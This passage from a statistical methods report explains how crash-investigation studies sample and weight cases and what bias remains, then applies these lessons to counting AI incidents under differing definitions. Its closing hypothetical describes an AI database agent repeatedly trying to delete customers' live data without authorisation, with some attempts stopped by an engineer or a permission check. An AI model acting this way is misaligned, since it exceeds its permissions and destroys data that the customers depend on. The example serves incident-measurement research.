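| A qualifying crash occurred, but the survey missed it | 795 | 16% |
| The survey investigated a crash | 2,113 | 43% |

The plan would have worked only if nearly every block had produced a crash, but a third of them had nothing to investigate. This wasted staff time but did not harm the sample. The missed crashes are more worrying. Researchers missed 795 because they either didn't catch the radio message or arrived after the scene was clear. Scenes probably clear fastest after minor crashes, so the sample may include too few of these. The survey missed the crash in 27% of the blocks where a qualifying crash is known to have happened.

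The researchers responded to more than 6,000 crashes over the year, but found on arrival that many did not qualify.

### CISS: drawing from police reports

CISS selects crashes after police have written reports on them. *Crash Investigation Sampling System* (Zhang, Noh and colleagues, 2019) describes how it samples in three stages, first counties, then police jurisdictions, then individual reports. A single random draw from all the reports in the country would be ideal but impractical, because there are more than 5 million of them and in some places a technician has to go to the police station to read paper copies.

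For the first stage, the designers combined 3,117 counties into 1,784 possible sites. A site had to be small enough for technicians to drive around, ideally no more than 65 miles across in urban areas and 130 in rural ones, but large enough to have enough fatal crashes. A technician handles about 100 cases a year, and the designers wanted at least five of them to be fatal. Since the number of fatal crashes varies by chance, a site that averages five a year would fall short in 44% of years. A site that averages eight would do so in only 10%, so the designers made eight the standard, though they relaxed it in regions where fatal crashes are rare. They also allowed larger sites in the West, up to 250 miles across.

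They then sorted the sites into strata by region, urban or rural location, and features such as traffic volume. Within each stratum, sites with more severe crashes and more new cars had a higher chance of selection.

The designers didn't know how much money CISS would have in future years, so they drew nested samples of 96, 73, 49, 40, 32, 24 and 16 sites. Each smaller sample is a random subset of the next larger one. NHTSA can add or close sites when its budget changes and still have a nationally representative sample, without having to train new technicians and get new police forces to cooperate at every site.

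At the second stage, CISS draws police jurisdictions within each site, again favouring those with more crashes of interest. In 2017, when CISS had 24 sites, 168 of the 182 selected jurisdictions cooperated.

In the third stage, technicians collect the new reports from the selected jurisdictions each week, sort them by injury severity and vehicle age, and draw one to four for the site. The designers chose a weekly draw because much of the evidence from older crashes is often gone.

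The draw has to favour severe crashes while leaving every crash some chance. Each report gets a target probability p, which is higher for the types NHTSA wants most, and a random number u between 0 and 1. The computer then calculates

u(1 − p) / p(1 − u)

and selects the reports with the lowest results. Take a fatal crash with a p of 0.8 and a minor one with a p of 0.1. If both draw a u of 0.5, the fatal crash gets 0.25 and the minor one gets 9, so the fatal crash goes first. The minor crash would have to draw a u below about 0.03 to overtake it.

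This method, called Pareto sampling, also helps replace crashes whose evidence has disappeared. CISS draws its sample on Tuesday. If a technician finds before Friday that someone has already repaired or removed the key vehicle, the computer repeats the draw with one more place. It uses the same random numbers, so the new draw usually just adds the next report in line. In 2017, CISS lost 288 of its 2,331 selected reports (12%) because the key vehicle was unavailable. Replacements keep the technicians busy, but they don't correct the bias that results if the lost crashes differed from the rest.

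### Sampling severe crashes more heavily

If CISS drew 2,000 crashes with equal probability, only about 10 would be fatal, too few for useful analysis. Nearly 500 would be crashes of older cars in which nobody was hurt. The designers therefore set a target share for each of ten groups. Each crash goes into the first group that fits it in the designers' list, which the table reorders by severity. "New" vehicles are up to four years old, "middle-aged" ones five to nine, and "old" ones ten or more.

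| Worst injury in the vehicle | Vehicle | Share of crashes | Share of planned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Any age | 0.51% | 5% |
| Incapacitating injury | New | 0.93% | 10% |
| | Middle-aged | 1.28% | 6% |
| | Old | 1.54% | 6% |
| Lesser or unknown injury | New | 8.71% | 20% |
| | Middle-aged | 11.31% | 12% |
| | Old | 11.87% | 10% |
| None | New | 17.48% | 15% |
| | Middle-aged | 22.51% | 10% |
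| | Old | 23.83% | 6% |

Under this plan, a fatal crash is about 39 times as likely to enter the sample as an injury-free crash of an old car. In a sample of 2,000, each of the 100 fatal crashes would represent about 96 crashes, and each of the 120 injury-free crashes of old cars would represent about 3,700.

CISS's sampling plan considers vehicle age as well as severity. It samples crashes that incapacitate someone in a new vehicle at an even higher rate than fatal crashes, because NHTSA uses CISS to judge vehicle designs and safety systems, and the newest ones are in new cars. A study with a different question would divide its sample differently. For example, this plan would work badly for studying how poorer drivers fare in crashes, because it gives old cars the least attention.

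Some of the people NHTSA consulted wanted it to drop minor crashes. The agency refused because it needs them to estimate relative risk. If an air bag prevents most serious injuries in a certain type of collision, a file of severe crashes would leave out the people who walked away because the air bag worked. Similarly, a study that investigated only the AI incidents that ended in serious harm would leave out those in which a safeguard prevented it.

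### Why more sites are better than more cases

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between investigating many crashes in a few places and a few crashes in each of many places. Crashes in the same county tend to resemble each other because they share roads, weather, traffic and police practices. After investigating many crashes in one county, researchers therefore learn less from another crash there than from one in a new county.

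If n is the number of sites, m the number of jurisdictions per site and k the number of cases per jurisdiction, the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) is roughly

A/n + B/(n × m) + C/(n × m × k)

A measures how much sites differ, B how much jurisdictions within a site differ, and C how much crashes within a jurisdiction differ. Doubling the number of sites halves all three terms, but doubling the number of cases per jurisdiction halves only the last. Even a team that investigated every crash in 14 counties would still be uncertain about crashes in other counties.

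Zhang and colleagues compared designs that cost the same but had different minimum workloads per site. These are the results for the smallest budget they considered, with a standard error that combines seven key estimates, such as the share of crashes in which a vehicle rolled over. (The fractions of a site come from the optimisation.)

| Minimum cases per site per week | Sites | Cases per year | Standard error, percentage points |
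|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 35.5 | 1,590 | 3.78 |
| 1.5 | 27.2 | 1,865 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 2,065 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 2,382 | 4.60 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 2,549 | 4.99 |

The design in the last row investigates 60% more crashes than the design in the first but is less precise. When the designers doubled the budget at the lowest workload, the best number of sites rose from 35.5 to 98.3, while the number of cases per site fell from about 45 to 35. The model assumes simple random sampling at every stage, but this simplification is unlikely to reverse such a clear pattern. The pattern suggests that researchers would learn more about AI incidents from a few hundred cases at each of many companies than from thousands at two.

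### How CISS has grown

CISS has followed the nested plan as its funding rose, with 24 sites in 2017, 32 from 2018, 40 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. By 30 April 2026 it had 65 and expected to add eight more, according to a contract notice, NHTSA's *Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS)* (2026). (The agency's web page, NHTSA's *Crash Investigation Sampling System*, still showed 57 sites in August and appears to be out of date.)

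Zhang and colleagues left pedestrians, motorcycles and large trucks out of the original design because a small general sample would contain few such crashes. They argued that a special study of each would be more efficient. Congress later asked for the wider scope in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, as NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) explains. After adding pedestrians and motorcycles, NHTSA planned to include vehicles over 10,000 pounds from 2026.

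The new groups have their own target shares of cases. Brophy reports 7% for non-motorists, or about 375 cases in 2024, and 6% for motorcycles in 2025. That is enough cases to describe such crashes in general, but probably not enough to study a narrower group such as children on bicycles.

It isn't clear how many cases the full 73 sites will produce. NHTSA assumes 14,600 a year in its notice, or 200 per site, while Brophy estimates about 11,000, or 150 per site. The sites averaged 125 cases each in 2023, so Brophy's estimate looks more realistic.

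### What investigators collect

A GIDAS team has two technicians, a physician, a coordinator and two vehicles. The technicians keep one vehicle at the scene while they take photographs and record the evidence, and the physician can take the other to follow the injured to hospital. The team also questions witnesses, visits scrap yards and reconstructs the accident. GIDAS now records an average of more than 2,500 data points per accident.

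CISS technicians collect similar evidence, but they have to track it down. They look for any skid marks, fluid spills and damaged guard rails left at the scene, then locate and inspect the vehicles. They interview an average of 2.25 people per crash, for about 20 minutes each.

Most of this depends on people cooperating voluntarily. For a full year with 73 sites, NHTSA expects more than 14,000 visits to tow yards and nearly 22,000 medical records from 628 hospitals. Hospitals are allowed to share records with NHTSA because it is a public health authority. In Germany, VUFO asks everyone involved in an accident for consent to use their personal data, and deletes the data of anyone who refuses or doesn't reply. It also stays out of police and court inquiries into who was at fault, which presumably makes people more willing to talk.

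Researchers in an on-scene study sometimes have to investigate a crash without going to the scene. When a bus carrying prisoners crashed in the Dresden area in 2025, the authorities didn't want researchers there for security reasons. The team followed up by letter, though VUFO wondered whether it would get replies from the prison.

### Arriving early or having a list

The table compares the three designs. The CISS column describes it before the recent expansion.

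| | GIDAS | NMVCCS | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the study samples | Shifts, then accidents | Places and time blocks, then the first qualifying crash | Places, then police reports |
| When investigators arrive | Soon after the accident | Before the scene is clear | Usually days later |
| Area covered | Two regions (now three) | United States | United States |
| Hours covered | All | 6 a.m. to midnight | All |
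| Crashes that qualify | Any with an injury | Light vehicle towed, ambulance sent | Passenger vehicle towed |
| Cases per year | About 2,000 | 2,113 (2005–06) | 3,997 (2023) |

The main benefit of arriving early is better evidence about what came before the crash. NMVCCS researchers could ask drivers what they had seen and done while they still remembered it clearly, and check the answers against the marks on the road. A week later, a driver may have forgotten, or settled on an account that helps their insurance claim.

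The main drawback of investigating crashes on scene is the time researchers spend waiting for them. The 48 NMVCCS researchers completed an average of 44 cases each in the year to June 2006, while the CISS designers expected about 100 per technician. The two kinds of investigation differ, so the comparison is rough, but the on-scene method seems to take about twice as much labour per case. GIDAS teams complete more cases per shift because they keep taking accidents after the first one, and because each team covers a single area with a steady supply. But the GIDAS results can be applied to the whole of Germany only by assuming that accidents elsewhere resemble those in its regions.

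A list also lets the designers choose how often to select each kind of crash. CISS technicians go through more than 150,000 police reports a year, so they know how severe each crash was before they decide whether to investigate it, and can select fatal ones at a higher rate. NMVCCS researchers had to take the first qualifying crash. GIDAS ends up with too many severe accidents because of what the police pass on, not because its designers chose to. With a list, investigators also know which selected crashes they failed to investigate. A team that misses a radio message may never find out about the crash unless someone checks the police files later.

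None of the three studies can include a crash that nobody reports to the police. The CISS list is complete only for police-reported crashes in the selected jurisdictions.

Investigators lose less by arriving late now that many cars have an event data recorder, which typically stores speed and braking for the last few seconds before a crash. The data are still there after the car has been towed. NHTSA had more than 31,000 such files by January 2025. Investigators can't always read the recorders, though. The Dresden team tried to read about 40 in 2024 and succeeded with 22, and in 2025 it succeeded with 26 out of 35. The recorders also don't show where the driver was looking.

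With AI incidents, how much an investigator loses by starting late would depend largely on how long companies keep their logs. If the full record of a conversation survives for a year, an investigator can pick cases from a list of past reports and lose little except what the user has forgotten. But if the company deletes the record after a month, it will be gone by the time a study has waited for enough reports to accumulate.

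NHTSA now hopes to recover some of the on-scene evidence it gave up when it chose to work from police reports. The infrastructure act asked it to explore on-scene response, and in January 2025 Brophy listed on-scene protocols among the priorities for CISS. NHTSA will again have difficulty selecting crashes, because technicians will need to reach the scene before police have written a report.

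## How crash samples are weighted to police records, and what bias remains

Severe crashes are overrepresented in both GIDAS and CISS. In GIDAS this is because of how the team hears about accidents, while in CISS NHTSA deliberately oversampled severe crashes. Researchers correct for this by weighting both samples to match totals from police records. The weighting works well for some crash characteristics and poorly for others, and it can't account for crashes that the police never recorded.

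### Which Hannover accidents reach the sample

An accident that happens during a GIDAS shift enters the sample only if the police or rescue services report it to the team and the team then documents it. Pfeiffer and Schmidt give the reporting and documentation rates for Hannover in 2000.

| Worst injury in the accident | Reported to the team | Documented, of those reported | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
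| Slight | 34.3% | 84.5% | 29.0% |
| Serious | 66.3% | 88.4% | 58.6% |
| Fatal | 75.0% | 96.3% | 72.2% |

The last column is the product of the other two. A fatal accident was about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample as one with only slight injuries.

Suppose 1,000 accidents happen during the team's shifts, of which 850 are slight, 140 serious and 10 fatal. At these rates the team would document about 247 slight accidents, 82 serious ones and 7 fatal ones, or 336 in total. Serious and fatal accidents would make up 26.6% of this sample, compared with 15% of all accidents during the shifts.

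Nearly all of the distortion comes from the reporting stage. If the team had heard about all 1,000 accidents and documented the same proportions, 15.7% of its sample would be serious or fatal. In *Hochrechnung von Daten aus Erhebungen am Unfallort*, a longer German report on the same data, Hautzinger, Pfeiffer and Schmidt (2006) therefore expect little gain in accuracy from adding a second team on busy shifts while so few accidents are reported to the first. They would rather raise the reporting rate, and they value a sound sample more than reaching the target of 1,000 accidents a year.

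The sample misses some slight injuries partly because the police control centre often doesn't know how badly anyone is hurt, which VUFO calls the most common reason for not reporting an accident. Also, someone who felt fine at the scene may see a doctor hours or days later. The police then reclassify the accident, but the researchers almost never find out. Hautzinger and colleagues point out that these accidents had no chance of selection.

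Accidents at night were also underrepresented. In 2000, those between midnight and 6 a.m. made up 3.3% of the Hannover sample, compared with 6.1% of the accidents in the official statistics, because hardly any reports reached the team at night. With full reporting, the sample might instead have had too many of them, since the team usually has time to document every accident reported in those hours.

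### Matching the sample to police totals

Weights can undo the uneven selection by severity. Each accident's weight is one divided by the selection rate for its severity, which in the example gives 3.45 for a slight accident, 1.71 for a serious one and 1.39 for a fatal one. The 336 documented accidents then represent 850 slight, 140 serious and 10 fatal accidents, and the share that is serious or fatal returns to 15%. Doubling all three weights would also cover the hours when the team is off duty, without changing the shares.

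Researchers can work out these selection rates only after the year has ended, by comparing the sample with the official statistics, which is a form of post-stratification. They divide accidents into groups and give each documented accident a weight equal to the number of accidents the police recorded in its group divided by the number the team documented. If the police recorded 300 accidents in a group and the team documented 60, each of the 60 gets a weight of 5.

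The usual GIDAS method divides accidents into 24 groups by severity (three levels), time of day (four periods), and whether they happened inside or outside a built-up area. For Hannover in 2000, weighting reduced the share of serious or fatal accidents in the sample from 25.8% to 14.0%, close to the official 13.8%.

This method assumes that the documented accidents in each group resemble the ones the team missed. The assumption is riskiest when a group contains few documented cases. In 2000, accidents with slight injuries happened between midnight and 6 a.m. in built-up parts of the Hannover region in 49 weeks, but the team documented such accidents in only 10 weeks. Night accidents therefore received the highest weights, so a few of them represented many others.

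The remaining bias also depends on which groups are used for weighting. Hautzinger, Pfeiffer and Schmidt, in *Expansion of GIDAS Sample Data to the Regional Level*, tried weighting by severity and kind of accident but not by time of day. This corrected for severity but made the time-of-day bias slightly worse. The share of night accidents in 2000 fell from 3.3% to 2.8%, when it should have risen to 6.1%.

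### Why the weights must use police coding

The team and the police sometimes disagree about how severe an accident was. Hautzinger and colleagues had both classifications for 1,048 Hannover accidents from 2000, and the two differed on severity in 134 of them, or 13%. The team rated 72 accidents as slight that the police had rated as serious, and did the reverse for 61.

The team records accidents more carefully than the police do, so its classification is probably more accurate. But the weights must use the police classification, because the official totals are based on it.

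In an invented example, the police record 800 slight and 200 serious accidents, and the team documents 200 of the slight ones and 100 of the serious ones. Based on police coding, each documented slight accident gets a weight of 4 and each serious one a weight of 2. The team's physician then finds that 30 of the 100 "serious" accidents were really slight, and that the police coded all the others correctly. With these weights, the 70 accidents that really were serious represent 140, which is the best estimate of the true number.

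If the researchers regrouped the accidents by the physician's classification before weighting, they would scale those 70 accidents up to the police total of 200. Their estimate would then contain the police's mistake, despite the physician's better information.

To use police coding, researchers need the police report on every accident in the sample. Hautzinger and colleagues matched police reports to 1,063 of the 1,105 accidents that the Hannover team documented in 2000, and to 956 of 1,031 in 2001. The official database may differ from the original reports because statisticians correct implausible entries. One Dresden report from 2001 listed 11 people with slight injuries, but the official data for the region contained no such accident. Hautzinger and colleagues recommend that police add the GIDAS case number to their records so that researchers can find each accident in the corrected database.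 For the same reasons, a study that weights AI incidents to a company's log would need the company's classification of each case and a shared case number.

### Testing the correction

A weighted sample always matches the police totals for the characteristics used to weight it, but this match is little evidence that the sample is accurate on other characteristics. Researchers run in-depth studies to learn things that the police don't record, such as collision speed, so they can't use official statistics to confirm their weighted estimates of these things.

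Hautzinger and colleagues partially tested the weighting by leaving out some characteristics that the police record, then checking whether the weighted sample still matched the official figures for them. To measure the misfit, they squared the difference between the sample share and the official share in each category, divided by the official share, added up the results, and took the square root. A misfit of 0 is a perfect match. Before weighting, the severity of accidents in Hannover in 2000 had a misfit of 0.35.

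They compared the usual method with two alternatives. A two-stage method accounted for how many weeks of the year had produced a documented accident of each type. A hierarchical method replaced location with the kind of accident, such as a collision with a pedestrian. It used this finer division only for accidents with slight injuries, because there were too few severe ones to divide further. The table leaves out the two-stage method, which gave results similar to the usual method's.

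| Characteristic (Hannover, 2000) | Unweighted | Usual method | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of accident, such as loss of control | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Injury severity of each person | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Class of road | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Means of transport | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Number of road users involved | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Influence of alcohol | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
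| Time since getting a driving licence | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sex | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Light conditions | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Total** | **1.31** | **1.07** | **0.99** |

Weighting reduced the total misfit by only about a fifth, from 1.31 to between 0.99 and 1.09 depending on the method. Even this overstates the benefit. Two thirds of the improvement under the usual method comes from each person's injury severity, which is almost the same as the severity of the accident, a characteristic used for weighting. Excluding injury severity, the total falls only from 1.08 to 1.00.

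Some characteristics fitted worse after weighting, including light conditions and driving experience. These changes are small enough to be chance, since even a perfectly random sample of 1,000 accidents would typically have a misfit of around 0.05 to 0.08 on a characteristic with three to seven categories. But chance can't explain a misfit of 0.34 for the type of accident. Accidents in which a driver lost control made up 26.0% of the sample before weighting and 24.4% afterwards, while the official share was 16.1%. Anyone relying on the weighted data would have overestimated this problem by half. (Many police reports in the sample lacked the type of accident, which may account for some of the gap.)

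Collisions with a vehicle that was driving ahead or waiting made up 13.2% of the sample and 19.2% of the official total. The usual weighting raised their share only to 13.6%. Neck pain after such a collision often begins hours later, so part of the gap may come from accidents whose injuries came to light too late to be included in the sample. The weighting can't correct for such omissions, because it treats all slight accidents at a given place and time of day as interchangeable.

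The choice of method also affects the results that researchers want from an in-depth study. The table shows the highest collision speed in each accident, averaged across accidents.

| Hannover, 2000 | All accidents | Collisions between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 40.7 km/h | 46.1 km/h |
| Usual method | 38.9 km/h | 43.7 km/h |
| Two-stage method | 39.7 km/h | 46.0 km/h |
| Hierarchical method | 38.0 km/h | 40.8 km/h |

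All the methods lower the average because they give less weight to severe accidents. But for collisions between cars, their averages differ by up to 5 km/h, and nobody can say which is closest to the true value.

Hautzinger and colleagues recommend designing separate weights for each important question. This is sensible because a bias in some characteristic does little harm if that characteristic is unrelated to what the researchers want to estimate. As a result, no single set of weights will suit everyone who uses the data. For collision speed, they chose the police characteristics that best predicted it, which were severity, location and kind of accident. With these weights, the average collision speed for all accidents was 37.4 km/h.

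Weighting to the whole of Germany is even harder, because the weights must also correct for differences between the study regions and the country. Hautzinger and colleagues got the best fit by combining the Hannover and Dresden samples, but large deviations remained.

Weighting the Hannover sample to represent Germany made practically no difference to a statistical model of how collision speed varied with severity, location, road class and other characteristics. A skewed sample may therefore be more reliable for studying how such factors are related than for estimating how common each is. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the weighted and unweighted models were fitted to the same accidents and would share any bias caused by accidents missing from the sample.

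### Raking

Weighting by groups becomes harder as researchers add characteristics. Three characteristics gave GIDAS 24 groups. Adding the ten kinds of accident would give 240, many of them empty. Researchers also need to know how many accidents the police recorded in every group, but the authorities may publish only separate totals for severity and for time of day.

Raking requires only the separate totals for each characteristic. Researchers adjust the weights so that the weighted sample matches the totals for one characteristic, then for the next, and repeat until all of them match. Suppose a team documents 100 accidents, and the police recorded 1,000. Of those the police recorded, 800 were slight and 200 serious, and 700 happened by day and 300 at night.

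| | Day, slight | Day, serious | Night, slight | Night, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented accidents | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| After matching severity | 640 | 120 | 160 | 80 |
| After matching time of day | 589 | 111 | 200 | 100 |
| After repeating until both match | 596 | 104 | 204 | 96 |

The team documented 50 slight accidents and 50 serious ones, so to match severity it multiplies the slight ones by 16 and the serious ones by 4. This gives 760 accidents by day and 240 at night, so the next step lowers the day weights and raises the night ones. That changes the severity totals a little, leaving 789 slight accidents instead of 800, and further rounds remove the remaining error. A slight accident at night ends up with a weight of about 20, and a serious one by day with a weight of about 3.5.

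Raking lets researchers weight a small sample on more characteristics, but it takes the relationships between those characteristics from the sample itself. In this example, the documented accidents were more likely to be serious at night than by day, and the final weights preserve that pattern. If the pattern arose only because the team seldom heard about slight accidents at night, every total would still match the police records, but the estimate for serious night accidents would be too high.

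### How CISS builds its weights

CISS has an advantage over GIDAS because NHTSA sets the selection probabilities itself. Researchers can calculate most of a crash's weight from the sampling plan and need police totals only to refine it. Zhang and colleagues describe the weighting steps for 2017, when CISS had 24 sites.

Weighting begins with the *design weight*, which depends only on the sampling plan. If a site had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, a police jurisdiction within it a 1 in 2 chance, and a report from that jurisdiction a 1 in 20 chance, the report's design weight is 40 × 2 × 20 = 1,600.

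The researchers then adjusted the weights for non-response. Fourteen of the selected jurisdictions did not take part, so the others at the same site have to represent them. If the missing jurisdictions account for a fifth of a site's expected crashes, the weights of the rest rise by a quarter. The researchers also divided crashes into 71 groups by site and type of crash, and raised the weights of the investigated crashes in each group to make up for those lost because the key vehicle was unavailable. If a group lost 12% of its crashes, the overall rate that year, its weights would rise by about 14%.

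This adjustment again assumes that the lost crashes resemble the others in their group. A car that its owner has already repaired probably had less damage than average, so the sample may still overrepresent severe damage.

The third step, post-stratification, scales the weights to match the number of crashes of each type in the whole site. This is needed because crashes go unsampled in weeks when a site has no technician available, for example because of illness or training, and because the sampling method's probabilities are only approximate when the sample is small. Technicians count the site's crashes, including those in jurisdictions outside the sample, and the researchers scale the weights separately for urban and rural areas. If a site lacks counts by type, they use its total number of crashes, and if that is missing too, they skip this step.

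Fourth, they calibrate the weights to the population. NHTSA keeps the same sites for years, during which people may move between urban and rural areas. If the weighted urban sites represent 240 million residents but the latest census counts 252 million, they multiply the weights of urban crashes by 1.05. This works to the extent that the number of crashes is proportional to population.

Finally, the researchers cap the largest weights. They divide crashes into ten groups by injury and vehicle age, and no crash may account for more than 3% of its group's total weight. They spread any excess among the other crashes in the group and repeat this until none exceeds the limit. For instance, the 114 investigated crashes of old cars in which nobody was hurt represented 691,255 crashes, so the cap was about 20,700. Without it, a single crash with a weight of 60,000 could determine whether a rare feature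 looked common or almost absent. Capping makes the estimates depend less on chance, but it introduces a little bias because the capped crash now represents fewer crashes than the sampling plan implies.

To measure the remaining uncertainty, the researchers leave out each of the 24 sites in turn and recalculate the weights. The more an estimate varies across these versions, the less precise it is.

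Weighting greatly changes the results. In their guide for users of the data, Zhang and colleagues report that the final 2017 file had 2,035 crashes, of which 81 (4.0%) were fatal. After weighting, fatal crashes made up 0.57% of an estimated 2.78 million crashes, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Each investigated fatal crash represented an average of 195 crashes, while each injury-free crash of an old car represented about 6,060.

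Such unequal weights have a cost. When a few cases carry much of the total weight, an estimate depends heavily on them. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, and a common approximation is

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The 336 accidents in the Hannover example give about as precise an estimate as 314 equally weighted ones, so the weights reduce precision only slightly. For an estimate about all crashes, the 2,035 crashes that CISS investigated in 2017 are equivalent to at most about 1,010 equally weighted ones. Unequal weights within the ten groups and the similarity of crashes at the same site would lower that number further.

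### Crashes the police never record

If the police leave out certain crashes, the weighted sample does too, whichever method the researchers use. GIDAS and CISS are meant to describe only police-recorded crashes, but readers may still assume the results describe all crashes.

Telephone surveys give one estimate of how many crashes are missing from police records. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, collected data on 2,299 crashes, 697 of them unreported to the police. After weighting, about 30% of crashes were unreported, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981. Most of the crashes only damaged property, though some unreported ones caused injuries. CISS probably misses a smaller share, because it covers only crashes serious enough for a vehicle to need a tow. The telephone survey also misses some crashes, because people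 forget minor bumps and may not want to admit to a crash they hid from the police.

Hospital records provide another check, because many injured people seek treatment whether or not the police know about the crash. Researchers who match hospital and police records can also estimate how many victims are in neither, using a method called capture-recapture. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* applies this method to Bamako, the capital of Mali, in 2012. Health facilities had 3,587 records of victims, the police had 1,432, and 603 victims were in both sets.

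The police had therefore recorded 603 of the 3,587 victims known to health facilities, or 17%. If they recorded the same share of all victims, the 1,432 in their files were 17% of a total of about 8,500. The study's estimate, with a small statistical correction, is 8,512. Almost half of those victims, about 4,100, were in neither set of records.

| Outcome for the victim | Health facilities | Police | In both | Estimated total | Share the police recorded |
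|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious injury | 3,085 | 1,198 | 490 | 7,535 | 16% |
| Serious injury | 333 | 77 | 56 | 456 | 17% |
| Death | 54 | 57 | 31 | 99 | 58% |
| All, including unknown severity | 3,587 | 1,432 | 603 | 8,512 | 17% |

The police recorded deaths far more completely than injuries, but they recorded serious injuries hardly better than minor ones. Recording also seems to have varied somewhat with the victim's age and the type of vehicle, though these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Police files contained about 13% of the estimated victims under 15, and 14% of those in crashes involving a car.

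Capture-recapture depends on correctly matching victims across the two sets of records. A computer found 400 of the 603 matches, and the researchers found the other 203 by hand. With only the 400 automatic matches, the estimated total would have been about 12,800 instead of 8,512. The method also assumes that appearing in one set of records doesn't make a victim more likely to appear in the other. If police officers often take the injured to hospital, for example, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low.

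A third source can help reveal such a connection. Bhatti, Razzak and colleagues (2011), in *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, compared police files with records from an ambulance service and five hospital emergency departments for a 196-kilometre stretch of road in Pakistan.

Hospital records leave out crashes in which nobody sought treatment, so some researchers observe crashes directly. Khadka, Parkin and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, trained six shopkeepers at three dangerous locations to fill in a form for each crash on the stretch of road visible from their shops, and compared a year of these forms with police data. To estimate what crashes cost the United States in 2019, NHTSA studied unreported crashes using both surveys and observation inside cars. Observation doesn't depend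 on anyone's memory or willingness to report, but is practical only for a limited number of places or vehicles.

Weighting can leave a large bias even when police record accidents much more completely than in Bamako, whose rates don't apply to Hannover or the United States. Suppose the 1,000 accidents in the Hannover example are only those the police recorded, and that the police record half of all slight accidents, 90% of serious ones and every fatal one. The true numbers are then 1,700 slight, about 156 serious and 10 fatal. Serious or fatal accidents would make up 26.6% of the raw sample and 15% after weighting, but their true share would be about 9%.

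Researchers who knew what share of accidents the police record could raise the weights again to match the true totals. But the recorded slight accidents would then have to represent the unrecorded ones, which probably differ from them. A cyclist who falls on an icy path has little reason to call the police, and a drunk driver who hits a tree has a strong reason to avoid them. Hospital records can help estimate how many such accidents there are, but investigators who find their cases through the police will have no evidence from the scene of how these accidents happened.

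## Deciding what counts as an AI incident and where to find cases

A car crash is easy to recognise because it happens at a particular time and place and leaves a damaged vehicle. CISS could therefore at first simply check whether a passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many AI harms have no clear time, place or physical damage. A teenager who grows dependent on a chatbot over six months has no date of injury, and a lender's model can turn people down in forty towns while running in a data centre in another country.

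People who record AI incidents have rules for incidents whose date or place is unclear. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to use the date of the harmful event if they can find it, then the date the harm began, and failing those, the date of a lawsuit or even a news article. Discrimination that began in 2024 might therefore appear as a 2026 incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats the business location of the organisation using the system as the place of the incident if the provider doesn't know where it occurred. These rules are good enough for filing a report, but a study that relied on them could put incidents in the wrong year or country.

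### How the definitions differ

The main definitions disagree about near misses, indirect harm and repeated failures.

| | Near misses | Indirect harm | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Count if something outside the system prevented the harm | Counts if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI | Usually separate incidents, but a coordinated campaign can be one |
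| OECD | Count as "hazards", not incidents | Counts | A "series of events" can be one incident |
| EU "serious incident" | Don't count | Counts, except where users err in ways nobody could expect | Breaches of fundamental rights count only on a large scale |

Counting near misses as incidents can change the total a great deal. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so adding the hazards would raise its total by 58%. Some of the entries describe vulnerabilities or general patterns rather than events. Among 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database classifies by outcome, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. A definition restricted to actual harm would keep between 41 and 85 of them, depending on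 how many of the unclear cases caused harm.

Researchers also have to decide how to handle unclear cases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, assumed the worst in such cases when they coded 499 incidents. In one, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. This approach is defensible for a catalogue of risks, but it would inflate an estimate of how often harm occurs.

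The AI Incident Database counts only some near misses as near harms. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked as designed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader working definition that includes any event that could have resulted in harm but didn't.

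To see the effect of these choices, suppose an AI agent that manages databases for business customers tries 200 times in one month to delete live data without authorisation.

| What happened | Events | AI Incident Database | OECD incident | EU serious incident | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer lost the data for good | 10 | 10 | 10 | up to 10 | 10 |
| The customer restored the data after a costly day offline | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
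| An engineer stopped the command in time | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The agent's own permission check blocked it | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| **Total** | **200** | **60** | **40** | **up to 10** | **200** |

The European figure would be zero unless the agent was a high-risk system, which an ordinary database tool probably isn't. Even then, the harm would have to be serious. Under the Commission's draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it as intended. The loss should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, a test that is hard to apply to a customer list. The draft covers lost records more directly under critical infrastructure, where a disruption is irreversible if patient data or financial transactions are lost and nobody can reconstruct them.

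A study of this agent should record all four groups but count them separately. The 140 blocked commands did no harm, but investigators need them to measure how often the permission check works.

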